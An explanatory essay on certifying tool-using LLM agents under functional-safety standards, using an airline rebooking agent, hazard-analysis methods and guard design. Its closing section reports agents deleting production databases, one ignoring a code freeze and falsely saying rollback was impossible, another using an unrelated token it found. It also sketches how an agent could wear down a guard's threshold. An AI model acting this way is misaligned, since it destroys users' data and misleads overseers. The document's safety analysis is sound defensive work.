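# Safety certification of AI agents that change databases and call software tools

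## Functional safety, commissioning and agents that write to databases

Functional safety is the part of a system's overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when needed. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it doesn't count as functional safety because it doesn't respond to anything. The International Electrotechnical Commission gives this example in a basic guide (IEC, 2004). It also publishes the field's general standard, IEC 61508, whose current edition is *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010). The process, nuclear and machinery industries have their own versions.

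Engineers use these standards to show that the controllers and shutdown systems of plants, trains and machines are safe enough to run. They work in stages, including commissioning, when they check an installed system and bring it into service. Companies now also connect language models to live software. A *learned agent* is a system in which a trained model, usually a large language model, chooses actions, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or deleting a file, and carries them out through tools. Some of these agents write to databases on which thousands of people depend. They are much like plant controllers in that their mistakes take effect without anyone else having to act on them.

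### A tank, a gauge and a switch

In December 2005, petrol was arriving by pipeline at a six-million-litre tank in the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. Engineers would call the tank the *equipment under control*, meaning the thing that can do harm. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in a control room, where staff managed the filling. The gauge, screen and staff made up the control system. The hazardous event was an overflow. To prevent it, the tank had a separate high-level switch, set above the gauge's alarm levels and designed to close the inlet valves and sound an alarm. Closing the valves was the *safety function*. A tank with nothing flowing into it was the *safe state*, the condition in which the situation stops getting worse.

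According to the British regulators' report, the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the gauge's display froze at 3:05 a.m. on 11 December while the tank kept filling. The gauge's three alarms depended on the frozen reading, so they did not sound, and the control room staff were used to relying on alarms. The switch also failed to act, because the contractor's staff had installed it without the padlock needed to hold its check lever in the working position. They apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 5:37 a.m., and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded just after six. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

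The switch was only seventeen months old. The failure was in the chain of design, instructions, fitting and testing around it, which IEC 61508 is meant to govern.

### The life cycle in order

The standard divides the work into sixteen phases, from first concept to scrapping. Engineers first define the equipment and its boundary. They then carry out a *hazard and risk analysis*, listing what could go wrong, including foreseeable misuse and deliberate malice, and estimating how bad it would be and usually how often it would happen. For this analysis, they consider the equipment and its control system without any protection. The safety consultant Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, complains that parts of the rail and air-traffic industries miss this, analysing how reliable their protective systems are before asking how much risk those systems have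 to remove.

Engineers write the *safety requirements* next. They assign a safety function to each hazardous event and state what the function must do and how dependably it must do it. IEC (2022), a set of introductory slides, gives the example of a valve that keeps a pressure vessel from rupturing. The valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, and the function must cut the risk by a factor of 150. Engineers then divide the requirements between electronic systems and other measures, such as the retaining wall around a petrol tank. They also plan operation, validation and commissioning before anything is built.

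*Design* covers the hardware and the software. In *installation and commissioning*, engineers put the system in place and check that it works as designed. In *validation*, they test the installed system against the safety requirements, since a switch wired exactly as drawn may still sit too high on the tank to meet them. During *operation*, the owner maintains the system and keeps testing it. If a *modification* affects safety, the engineers return to whichever earlier phase it affects. Throughout, assessors with a prescribed degree of independence judge whether the work has achieved functional safety.

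Some evidence supports giving the early phases this attention. The IEC slides cite a study in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive classified 34 control-system incidents by the phase in which the primary cause arose. Specification accounted for 44%, design and implementation for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%, so about two thirds of the causes were already present on the first day of service. Operation and maintenance accounted for 15%, and changes after commissioning for 20%. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, but the share caused by later changes is relevant to agents because a language model's supplier may replace the model several times a year.

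### Safety integrity levels

A *safety integrity level*, or SIL, is the part of a requirement that specifies how dependably a safety function must work. There are four levels, each with two sets of limits, and the set that applies depends on how often the function is needed. For a function needed no more than once a year, engineers use the probability that it fails dangerously when needed. For one needed more often, or continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

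| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | The hourly limits as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

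Suppose a machine without protection would kill someone about once in ten years. Adding a safety function that fails on one demand in 80 reduces this to about once in 800 years. Its failure probability of 0.0125 falls in SIL 1.

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. A "SIL 2 switch" is shorthand for a switch that can be used in a function of up to SIL 2. No one may set a failure target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single protective system, because IEC regards those figures as the lowest that relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

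### What a certificate is

Certification is an independent body's attestation that a product, process or system meets a stated set of requirements. IEC writes the standard but issues no certificates. Separate certification bodies, such as the German TÜV companies, issue them, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Conformity means demonstrating that the criteria for every relevant requirement have been met. Much of the certifier's examination therefore covers how people specified, built and tested the system. For design mistakes, there is often nothing else to examine, because their probability generally cannot be quantified and IEC allows a manufacturer that has met all the requirements to treat the numerical target as achieved.

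*Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), from the consultancy Gofore, explains that many assessments cover reusable components, called "compliant items". The certificate goes with the component into plants that the certifier has never seen. The plant's own life cycle has to cover whether someone then fits the padlock.

### From a request to a changed record

A learned agent changes a database indirectly. Suppose an airline passenger types that she can no longer fly tomorrow and would like to go on Friday. A conventional program combines her message with the airline's standing instructions and a description of each available tool, and passes the text to the model. The model outputs more text, which may be a reply to the passenger or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Here the tool call might name the rebooking tool and give her booking code, a flight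 number and Friday's date.

So far the database has not changed. The surrounding program reads the call, checks that it is well formed and passes it to the tool, which is ordinary software that holds the credentials for the database. The tool turns the request into a database command and executes it. Once the database commits the change, the new booking is visible on the website and at the check-in desk. The tool returns a confirmation or an error message, the program adds this result to the text, and the model runs again. The loop ends when the model outputs a reply instead of another call. Even a simple rebooking may repeat the loop three or four times.

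The model can act on the database only through tool calls, which are short pieces of structured text. A *guard*, which is conventional software with fixed rules, can inspect each call before the tool executes it and block it if necessary. This is a good point at which to check the agent's actions, but the information available is limited, as plant engineers will recognise from their own sensors. A call contains the agent's request but seldom the reason for it, so a cancellation that the passenger wanted looks the same as one that she did not.

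### The airline's agent

A hypothetical airline has a service agent with four tools. One searches flights and bookings without changing them. The other three issue refunds, move passengers to other flights and cancel bookings. The agent runs around the clock and makes 2,000 writes a day, or about 83 an hour. Most writes affect a single booking, but when a flight is cancelled, the agent has to deal with everyone on it. The rebooking and cancellation tools therefore also accept a flight number and date instead of a booking code.

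For this airline, a *dangerous write* is one that destroys or corrupts many customers' bookings. Suppose the agent is cancelling Friday's flight 214 but leaves out the date, and the tool treats a missing date as every date. One well-formed call then wipes out a season of bookings. Refunding one passenger twice is a much less serious mistake, which the accounts department can correct. The definition misses a flaw that corrupts a thousand bookings one at a time, which does as much damage even though no single write counts as dangerous.

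### Where the vocabulary fits and where it strains

The terms of the tank carry over as follows.

| Term | Buncefield | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment under control | The tank | The database and the services connected to it |
| Control system | Gauge, screen and control-room staff | The learned agent |
| Hazardous event | Petrol overflows | A dangerous write takes effect |
| Safety function | The switch closes the valves | The guard blocks the call |
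| Safe state | Nothing flows in | The bookings stay as they were |
| Demand | Petrol reaches the switch | The agent proposes a dangerous write |

Standards writers have already applied this arrangement to AI. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes a supervisor that keeps a machine-learning component within a safe subset of its possible actions. The scope of an ISO and IEC technical report, published in India by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), includes non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. An airline's guard is one such function.

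A database can arguably count as equipment. The formal definition runs from machinery and plant to things used for "other activities", and the ISO/IEC report extends it from single devices to systems. Fowler would include even the flow of traffic along a road, but he also holds that the equipment's essential property is to be inherently hazardous. A database fits that condition poorly, because petrol and traffic can hurt people directly, whereas a table of bookings does harm only through the people and programs that rely on it. The mapping can still hold, because IEC counts a decision-support tool whose erroneous results affect safety among its safety-related systems. But since the harm arises where the data is used, a hazard analysis has to follow the data out of the database, as far as the departure gate.

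Blocking an agent's call is less reliably safe than closing a valve. If the guard blocks a call to rebook a passenger from a cancelled flight, the bookings stay intact but the passenger is still booked on the cancelled flight. If the tool rebooks by deleting the old seat and then adding the new one, a guard that intervenes between the two commands leaves the passenger with no seat. The guard must therefore allow the whole change or block all of it. It also has no effect on writes by the website or by staff, which reach the same database without going through the agent.

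The agent fits the role of the controller well. Fowler points out that an operator who claims that a control function fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour must treat the control system as safety-related and build it to the standard. At 83 writes an hour, that limit is one dangerous write in about 8.3 million. An airline that wants to leave its agent outside the certificate cannot assume a lower rate, needs data to support even this one, and has to find the rest of the risk reduction elsewhere. How much the guard must contribute depends on how often the agent proposes a dangerous write. The guard inspects 83 calls an hour, but only the dangerous proposals count as demands, and nobody knows their rate on the first day.

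### When lost data counts as harm

The definition of "harm" is the hardest part of functional safety to apply to agents that write to databases. IEC 61508 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Older texts were narrower. Under IEC's 2004 guide, property damage counted only if it led to people being hurt.

Some data meet even the narrow test. A corrupted list of drug doses can injure a patient, and a corrupted airline booking that includes a request for medical oxygen is nearly as clear a case. Ordinary bookings are harder to classify, because one could argue that a customer's reservation is property, but the definition does not settle whether data count as property.

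The scope clause is a better basis for applying the standard. IEC describes the standard as mainly concerned with people and the environment, but adds that failures may have "serious economic implications", in which case it could be used for systems that protect "equipment or product". The process industry's version, available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2003), likewise permits use for "asset protection". These provisions permit such use but don't require it of an airline. This argument also depends on the earlier one, because a guard protects equipment only if the database is equipment.

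IEC sets no monetary threshold for "serious". The standard does set a rough lower limit, because it excludes any single system that can make the risk tolerable on its own without reaching SIL 1. The airline therefore does not need IEC 61508 if a guard that misses one dangerous write in five would be good enough.

Above that floor, a sensible test for data is whether anyone can restore them before somebody acts on them. A deletion that staff notice within minutes and reverse from a backup is an outage, which may be expensive but is a familiar problem for an IT department. A backup cannot fully repair the harm from corruption that goes unseen for a week, because by then customers have made new bookings on top of the bad ones and aircraft have left without passengers who had paid. There is a good case that a dangerous write of that sort falls under the economic clause, but the airline would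 have to support it with its own figures for cost and recovery time.

The clause looks likely to last, since it remains in the draft third edition, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as due in early 2027. The draft also adds a scope clause on which classes of AI technology the standard covers.

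## How functional-safety standards classify machine learning

The classes in the draft's new scope clause come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued in 2024. ISO and IEC prepared it because established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it. The scheme rates each use of AI by *technology class*, which depends on whether engineers have methods for showing that the technology is dependable enough, and by *usage level*, which depends on how close the technology is to a safety function. TR 5469 contains guidance and no requirements, but the safety engineer Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other outsiders tend to treat such documents as the profession's view of good practice.

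### Classes and usage levels

Technology belongs to class I if engineers can develop and review it under the existing standards. A formula whose weights an engineer chose by hand qualifies, and one whose weights came from data may also qualify if someone can analyse and verify them afterwards. Technology belongs to class II if the existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify further methods, such as additional testing, that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Technology belongs to class III if the existing standards do not fit it and no known methods achieve the necessary risk reduction.

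Each component has its own class. Engineers can review the numerical libraries that a neural network runs on as ordinary software, so the libraries fall in class I. According to TR 5469, the network itself is more likely to fall in class II or III. The program around the airline's model is also conventional software, so the difficulty lies in the model.

To justify class II, engineers consider three stages: acquiring data, learning from them and producing outputs. For each stage, they name the properties they want, find methods that address them and set criteria for accepting the results. An airline that rents a language model from a supplier usually sees only the last stage, so it can test the outputs but seldom knows what, if anything, the training data contained about cancelled flights.

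The usage levels run from A1, where the technology makes decisions inside a safety-related system, to D, where it cannot affect such a system. The table shows what ISO and IEC could offer for each combination.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known |
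| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions (for example, diagnostics) | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known |
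| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus further requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Outside the safety function, with segregation and behaviour control that prevent any effect on it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The entries for class III describe what the drafters knew in January 2024. They give an assessor no criteria, though they do not prohibit anything. Levels A1 to C cover only systems that do all their learning during development, so an agent that retrained itself on each day's conversations would fit only level D.

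### The agent as part of a safety function

If the airline installs no guard and instead instructs the agent to refuse any change that would damage many customers' bookings, the agent is both the control system and the protection against its own mistakes. It decides automatically whether a call goes ahead, so its usage level is A1.

A large language model that decides cancellations is probably in class III. According to TR 5469, learned parameters can be too complex to understand, analyse or verify, especially in neural networks. A large language model has billions of them. The supplier could argue for class II, but it would have to specify the properties of a safe cancellation decision and show that its methods achieve them. A long record of correct cancellations would not be enough, because it would not show which untested requests the model would handle correctly.

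Language models can also be used to write a safety function's source code. If the airline's programmers use one to write the guard, the usage level is B1, because the finished guard blocks calls automatically. There were no adequate methods for class III at that level either. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) gives a quick "no" when asking whether such code can satisfy the standards. The software part of IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements, and he thinks no human would take seriously a model-generated claim that they had all been met.

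The objection is weaker if people write the specification, review every line and run the tests themselves, because the evidence then comes from them. The third edition may give them a place to make this argument, because IEC has added requirements for software development tools. The new definitions cover a tool's impact and the detection of its errors.

### The agent outside the safety function

If the airline installs the guard and relies on it alone to stop dangerous writes, nobody has to certify the model's judgement. The existing standards apply to the guard in full because its rules are fixed. Engineers can write a specification for it, an assessor can read every rule, and a test can show whether a cancellation with a missing date gets through.

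That advantage depends on reaching level D. TR 5469 has no methods for class III technology at level C, and its example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The airline's agent raises the demand rate on the guard whenever it proposes a dangerous write. If the airline designs the guard on the assumption that this will happen once a year, its safety case relies on the agent's behaviour, and the agent belongs at level C.

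The airline can remove this reliance by treating every write as a possible demand and using conventional software to cap the agent at, say, 100 writes an hour. To stay below the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the guard must then let through fewer than one dangerous write in ten million. This target is much stricter than one for a guard that faces one demand a year. But it applies to fixed rules, which engineers know how to verify, and it stays the same when the supplier replaces the model.

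Level D is the better reading when the guard would be adequate however the agent behaved, though the text of TR 5469 does not settle the matter. A strict assessor might still insist on level C because the agent keeps placing demands on the guard. But any failing plant controller does the same, and IEC 61508 lets operators leave a controller uncertified if they claim low enough reliability for it. The conventional safety functions in TR 5469's scope would also be of little use if a class III controller always ruled out certification.

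### Proving segregation

TR 5469 gives a sandbox or a hypervisor as its example of segregation. A sandbox restricts a program to certain files and services, and a hypervisor divides one computer into several virtual ones. An annex to IEC's draft software requirements covers how to keep programs on one computer from interfering with each other. It distinguishes spatial independence, which concerns memory and data, from temporal independence, which concerns processing time. For the airline, spatial independence means that the agent's program cannot alter the guard's code or rules, and temporal independence means that it cannot delay the guard by using up the processor. If the guard still fails to answer in time, the tool must refuse the call.

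Running the guard on a separate machine resolves much of this, but the airline also has to show that the agent can reach the database only through the guard. The agent must not hold database credentials, and none of its tools may give it another way in. For example, a tool that runs program code could let the agent bypass the guard if that code could connect to the database directly.

The information the guard uses is harder to segregate. If the guard relies on a count of affected bookings included in the tool call, the agent is supplying the input to the safety function, so the guard should count the bookings itself. Even then, the agent can influence the count through writes it is allowed to make. Suppose the guard permits the cancellation of all bookings on a flight with fewer than five passengers. The agent could move passengers off a full flight one at a time until fewer than five remain,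 then cancel the rest. No sandbox would prevent this, because each write uses the proper tool. The engineers therefore have to trace every item of data the guard reads and establish whether the agent can change it.

This takes considerable work, but it concerns permissions, network connections and data flows, which people can inspect. An airline that made the agent part of the safety function would have to demonstrate something about the model itself.

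### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC's draft of February 2025 adds the classes to the general standard. The standard would apply to class I software and, together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. The clause does not address applying the standard to class III software. Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to use safety integrity levels (SILs) for the *hardware* that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore obtain a SIL for the processors that run a language model, but a customer could learn nothing from it about the model's decisions.

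The draft of the standard's software part, which IEC released for comment through BSI, the British standards body, is less clear. Its scope clause lists classes I, II and III together and omits the condition about TS 22440. The sentence appears to be an unfinished edit, but read literally, it would bring class III software into scope. According to the draft's foreword, its requirements on AI consist only of references to outside guidance, so even then the developer of a class III system would have no specific requirements to meet.

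Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026. IEC had not yet published the edition and listed it as in development. IEC's summary of the final draft still lists a clarification on AI among the changes to the scope, and the part containing the definitions covers all three classes. The summary does not include the wording of the clause, so the treatment of class III could differ from that in the 2025 draft.

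TS 22440, on which class II depends, is not complete either. According to BSI, a joint working group from the ISO and IEC committees on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety is writing it. The first part sets requirements for engineers to use alongside the applicable functional safety standards, whereas TR 5469 only gave guidance. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The new edition of IEC 61508 could therefore appear before the complete series it refers to.

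In July 2025, Ladkin reported that none of the people he knew who were working on the third edition saw any way for a deep neural network to meet the requirements of Part 3, the software part. Many of them were working on TS 22440, which he called much more detailed than TR 5469. He said it covers "encapsulated" networks, which are enclosed within a larger system that limits what they can do. His post is one engineer's account of his colleagues' views, not a committee decision. Still, it is consistent with the draft scope, which does not admit any class of learned software on performance alone, and it suggests that the specialists have focused on the structure around the network.

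### Objections to the classes

While TR 5469 was still a draft, Steimers and Bömer of Germany's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health criticized its classification in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article for KAN, a German commission that deals with occupational safety in standards. They objected that the classes depend solely on compliance with existing or future functional safety standards and ignore the features of the technology, although the report was written because those standards did not address AI. They also noted that the usage levels leave out the actual risk from the whole system and its application. An agent that rebooks passengers and one that schedules operations could therefore receive the same level.

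The published text of TR 5469 partly addresses this in a note that describes the factors in Clause 8 as highly relevant to classification. These factors include the degree of automation, the transparency of decisions and the complexity of the environment. KAN's article had suggested Clause 8 as a better tool. But the note does not explain how any factor should change the class, so two assessors could assign different classes based on the same factors.

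The hazard analysis and the safety integrity level (SIL) already deal with risk. The class indicates only whether engineers have methods for achieving the dependability that the SIL requires.

The circularity objection is strongest at the boundary between classes I and II, which depends on what the existing standards cover. The boundary between classes II and III depends on whether any adequate methods exist, including new ones. The advantage is that a technology can move from class III to class II when someone finds a way to verify it, without any change in the definitions. The drawback is that an airline learns nothing new from the classification, because to show that its agent belongs in class II, it must first assemble the methods that would make up most of the safety case.

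Ladkin criticizes how TR 5469 describes an AI system. In the wording he quotes, a model stores knowledge and an algorithm queries it, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm resembles a software library, which engineers can check in the usual way. Ladkin compares this with flight control systems that NASA tested from the 1990s, in which a neural network helped pilots fly aircraft after damage to the normal controls. The network was part of the controller, and its output helped to move the control surfaces or change engine thrust, so a wrong output could cause harm directly. He concludes that the scheme does not fit adaptive control, and that publishing TR 5469 would still leave such controllers inadequately covered.

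The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued instead describes a model and its parameters, and acknowledges that the parameters often contain knowledge related to the system's safety objectives. This answers the complaint that the learned part looked like a harmless store of facts, but it does not fully answer the complaint about control. According to a note, the three-stage diagram omits the feedback loops of AI systems that change the real-world situation. Ladkin was not writing about language models, but the airline's agent has such a loop, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

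Ladkin proposes to judge models by their precision, accuracy and traceability. A model is precise if the questions it answers have definite answers in the real world, accurate if its answers agree with them, and traceable if it can produce a chain of reasoning that shows its answers to be correct or justified. These terms suggest a sensible way for the airline to divide work between the guard and the agent. The number of bookings a call would delete is definite, and the guard can get it from the database. There may be no definite answer to whether a passenger really wants to cancel, and the agent has to judge that from the conversation. The agent can print a reason for its judgement, but it is traceable in Ladkin's sense only if that reason justifies the answer.

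### Medicine manufacturing and the exclusion of probabilistic models

European regulators took a more direct approach in draft Annex 22 to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines. The draft stated that manufacturers should not use dynamic, adaptive or probabilistic models, including generative AI and large language models, in critical applications, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports. According to Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, the draft covered only models whose parameters no longer change and that are deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. The draft allowed language models in non-critical uses, as the European Pharmaceutical Review notes. A comparable rule for airlines might let an agent answer questions about flights but not use the cancellation tool.

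Unlike TR 5469, the draft classifies models by their technical features. This makes it easier to apply, because a manufacturer can usually establish whether a model is still learning or gives varying answers. But a deterministic model can still be unsafe. For example, it could delete a season of bookings every time a call lacked a date. Its consistency would help engineers find and reproduce the fault, but only if they tested a call without a date.

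Drapeau identifies more specific conflicts between the draft's validation rules and language models. The draft requires manufacturers to prove that their test data are independent of the training data, which is difficult when they do not know what the model was trained on. It also requires explanations and calibrated confidence thresholds, but a language model may produce its explanation after the fact, and the probabilities it assigns to words do not measure whether a statement is true. These problems would remain even if the model's parameters were frozen and it always gave the same answer to the same input.

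The ban may not survive. Many respondents to the 2025 consultation opposed banning particular technologies outright and preferred rules based on intended use and how critical the application is, according to GMP Publishing. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first topic on EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) was how regulators might permit adaptive and probabilistic models. The agency was reconsidering its position and had asked for evidence on guardrails and other controls. Minutes from EMA (2026) give early 2027 as the planned publication date, and Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the annex as a draft in November. If the final version permits language models in critical work with suitable guardrails, manufacturers will have to produce evidence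 about those guardrails, much as the airline would for its guard.

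## Hazard analysis of an agent with tools, checked against real incidents

Before the airline can write rules for its guard, it needs to know which tool calls could destroy or corrupt many bookings. Engineers identify these calls in the hazard analysis, which they carry out as if the guard did not exist. Two hazard analysis methods suit an agent with tools. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers examine how each part of a system can fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they examine when each command from a controller would be unsafe.

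### Failure modes and effects analysis, tool by tool

In an FMEA, the analyst takes one part at a time, lists the ways it can fail and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. For example, a valve can stick open, stick closed or leak. Most software tool failures involve the parameters the tool receives or the result it returns. The airline's rebooking tool could receive another passenger's booking code, or a flight number without a date. It could delete the old seat and crash before adding the new one. It could also make the change but return an error, which could lead the agent to try again.

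The analyst traces the consequences of each error and notes what would reveal it. A wrong booking code moves the wrong passenger to Friday's flight, and that passenger will probably complain. A missing date could move a whole season's passengers on flight 214 to a single aircraft, but the tool prevents this because it checks for free seats and no aircraft has that many. The cancellation tool doesn't need free seats, so the same omission would cancel all of those passengers' bookings. Analysing the tools one by one is tedious, but it helps the analyst notice when one tool lacks a protection that another has by accident.

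Many companies then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Suppose the airline's analysts give the season-wide cancellation 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, which makes 40. A duplicate refund might get 3, 6 and 5, which makes 90, so it would be fixed first. Analysts can take a valve's likelihood score from maintenance records, but they have to guess the score for a new agent, and in this example the worst outcome ranks lower because of that guess. The airline would do better to rank by severity alone until it has operating data.

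FMEA also has trouble with calls that are wrong only in context. Cancelling every booking on Friday's flight 214 is correct once the airline has withdrawn the flight, but the same call made an hour before the withdrawal is a serious mistake. The tool works as its programmer intended in both cases.

### System-theoretic process analysis, call by call

STPA, which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. In the airline's diagram, passengers and staff instruct the agent, the agent calls the tools, and the tools change the database and return confirmations or errors. The diagram should also include the operations department, which decides whether a flight runs, although the agent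 never communicates with it.

For each command, the analyst asks in what circumstances it would be unsafe to issue it, omit it or issue it at the wrong time. For a continuous command such as braking, the analyst also asks whether it stops too soon or lasts too long. A tool call has no duration, so the closest equivalent is to ask whether it is repeated. The results for "cancel booking" might look like this.

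| The call is unsafe if the agent... | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| makes it | The call names flight 214 without a date, and the tool cancels every date | A season of bookings disappears |
| omits it | The airline has withdrawn Friday's flight, but its bookings stay active | Passengers travel to the airport for a flight that is not running |
| mistimes it | The agent cancels all of Friday's bookings before finding the passengers other seats | The list of active bookings no longer shows who needs a seat |
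| repeats it | The first call works but times out, and the agent repeats it after staff have scheduled a replacement flight under the same number | Passengers on the replacement flight lose their bookings |

A first version of the requirement for the top row might be that the agent must not cancel bookings on flights that the airline still intends to operate. A program can't check the airline's intentions, but it can check the operations department's list of withdrawn flights, which gives each flight's number and date. The requirement can therefore become: *the guard must block any call that would cancel more than one booking, unless every affected booking is for a flight number and date on the list of withdrawn flights.* The guard would block a call without a date, because most of the bookings it would cancel are for dates that are not on the list. The guard must look up the affected bookings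 itself, and the agent must not be able to edit the list.

This rule would still allow the mistimed call, because Friday's flight is on the list. To stop that call, the guard would also have to confirm that each passenger has another seat or a refund. No guard can deal with an omitted call, since there is nothing to block, so the airline needs another safeguard, such as a timer that alerts staff if a withdrawn flight still has active bookings after half an hour.

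The last step of STPA is to identify why the controller might issue each unsafe command. For an agent, the list of possible reasons has no obvious end, but the table does not depend on it. A guard that blocks the call when the date is missing works regardless of why the agent left it out.

### From requirements to enforceable rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents and turns the results into rules that software can check. Its example is a calendar agent with tools that list events, change events and send emails. A user schedules treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to the user's colleagues. The harm comes from information passing from one tool to another, even though all three tools work correctly and there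 is no attacker.

Analysts first list everyone the agent affects, including those who never use it, such as the others invited to the meeting. They write down what each person values and the loss that would violate it, such as a leak of private information for someone who values privacy. They then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and decide which losses to address. In the calendar example, they require the agent to leave private information out of emails about a change unless the user authorises it, and to promptly tell the other attendees about every change.

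Doshi and colleagues rewrite these requirements as exact specifications. The privacy requirement becomes a rule on data flows. People who are not attending an event may not see its details, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient may not see. The notification requirement becomes a rule on the order of calls. One email to every attendee must directly follow each update.

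Software outside the agent would intercept each call and apply the rules in four tiers. It would block some flows, require others, allow others without asking, and refer the rest to the user. An airline could use the same tiers to block the cancellation that has no date, require a new seat or a refund for every passenger on a withdrawn flight, allow a single rebooking, and ask staff about anything unusual.

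The tiers can conflict. One cautious policy in the paper blocks every email after the agent has listed the calendar. But the agent has to list the calendar to find a clash, so the policy would apparently also block the notices that the other rule requires. An analyst who asked only which calls are unsafe to make would miss this conflict.

The rules also need labels, because software cannot tell that an event's title is private unless it is labeled. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, to make each tool declare what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output is trustworthy. A tool that wrongly declared itself read-only would defeat any rule that relied on that label. For tools from outside a company, they suggest using trusted vendors or certified labels.

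Doshi and colleagues modelled this arrangement in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data to an outside email address. With the rules, it found none, and useful sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants, were still possible. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent with their purpose in that small model. The study did not run a language model or a real calendar, and it left the software that would intercept calls and trials on real tools to future work. It also did not compare the hazards that analysts find with STPA and without it.

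### Listing hazards from permissions

The airline's agent has four tools, so an analyst can list its calls in an afternoon. Many coding agents have a command line that can run almost any program, so nobody can list every command. An analyst can instead list every account and credential the agent can reach, and the worst action each one permits. The analyst doesn't need to explain why the agent would take that action.

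A rough check on the method is to ask, for each reported incident, whether an analyst with access to the system and its documentation would have written down the outcome the day before. This test favors the method, because whoever applies it already knows what happened. Reported incidents are also a poor guide to how often agents cause damage. The security vendor Cyera, which sells products for controlling agents' access to data, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That count doesn't give a rate without the number of agents that ran uneventfully.

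### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was to change. The agent still ran commands that wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live production database, and development work used that same database. The freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters did not change what the agent's database access allowed. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish the whole sequence of events, so the exact destructive command is unclear. It also doubted whether such a quickly built project counted as production.

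Lemkin recovered the data manually, although the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent also said that it had panicked, but since it was wrong about the rollback, its explanation of its own behavior deserves no more trust.

A hazard analysis would have needed only one line to cover this incident, stating that the agent can delete live records. To write that line, the analyst would have had to check which database the agent was connected to. SaaStr says it never imagined there was only one database. Replit now gives published applications a separate production database.

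### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by its founder, Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April. The coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a `volumeDelete` command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In nine seconds, the command deleted the storage volume that held the production database.

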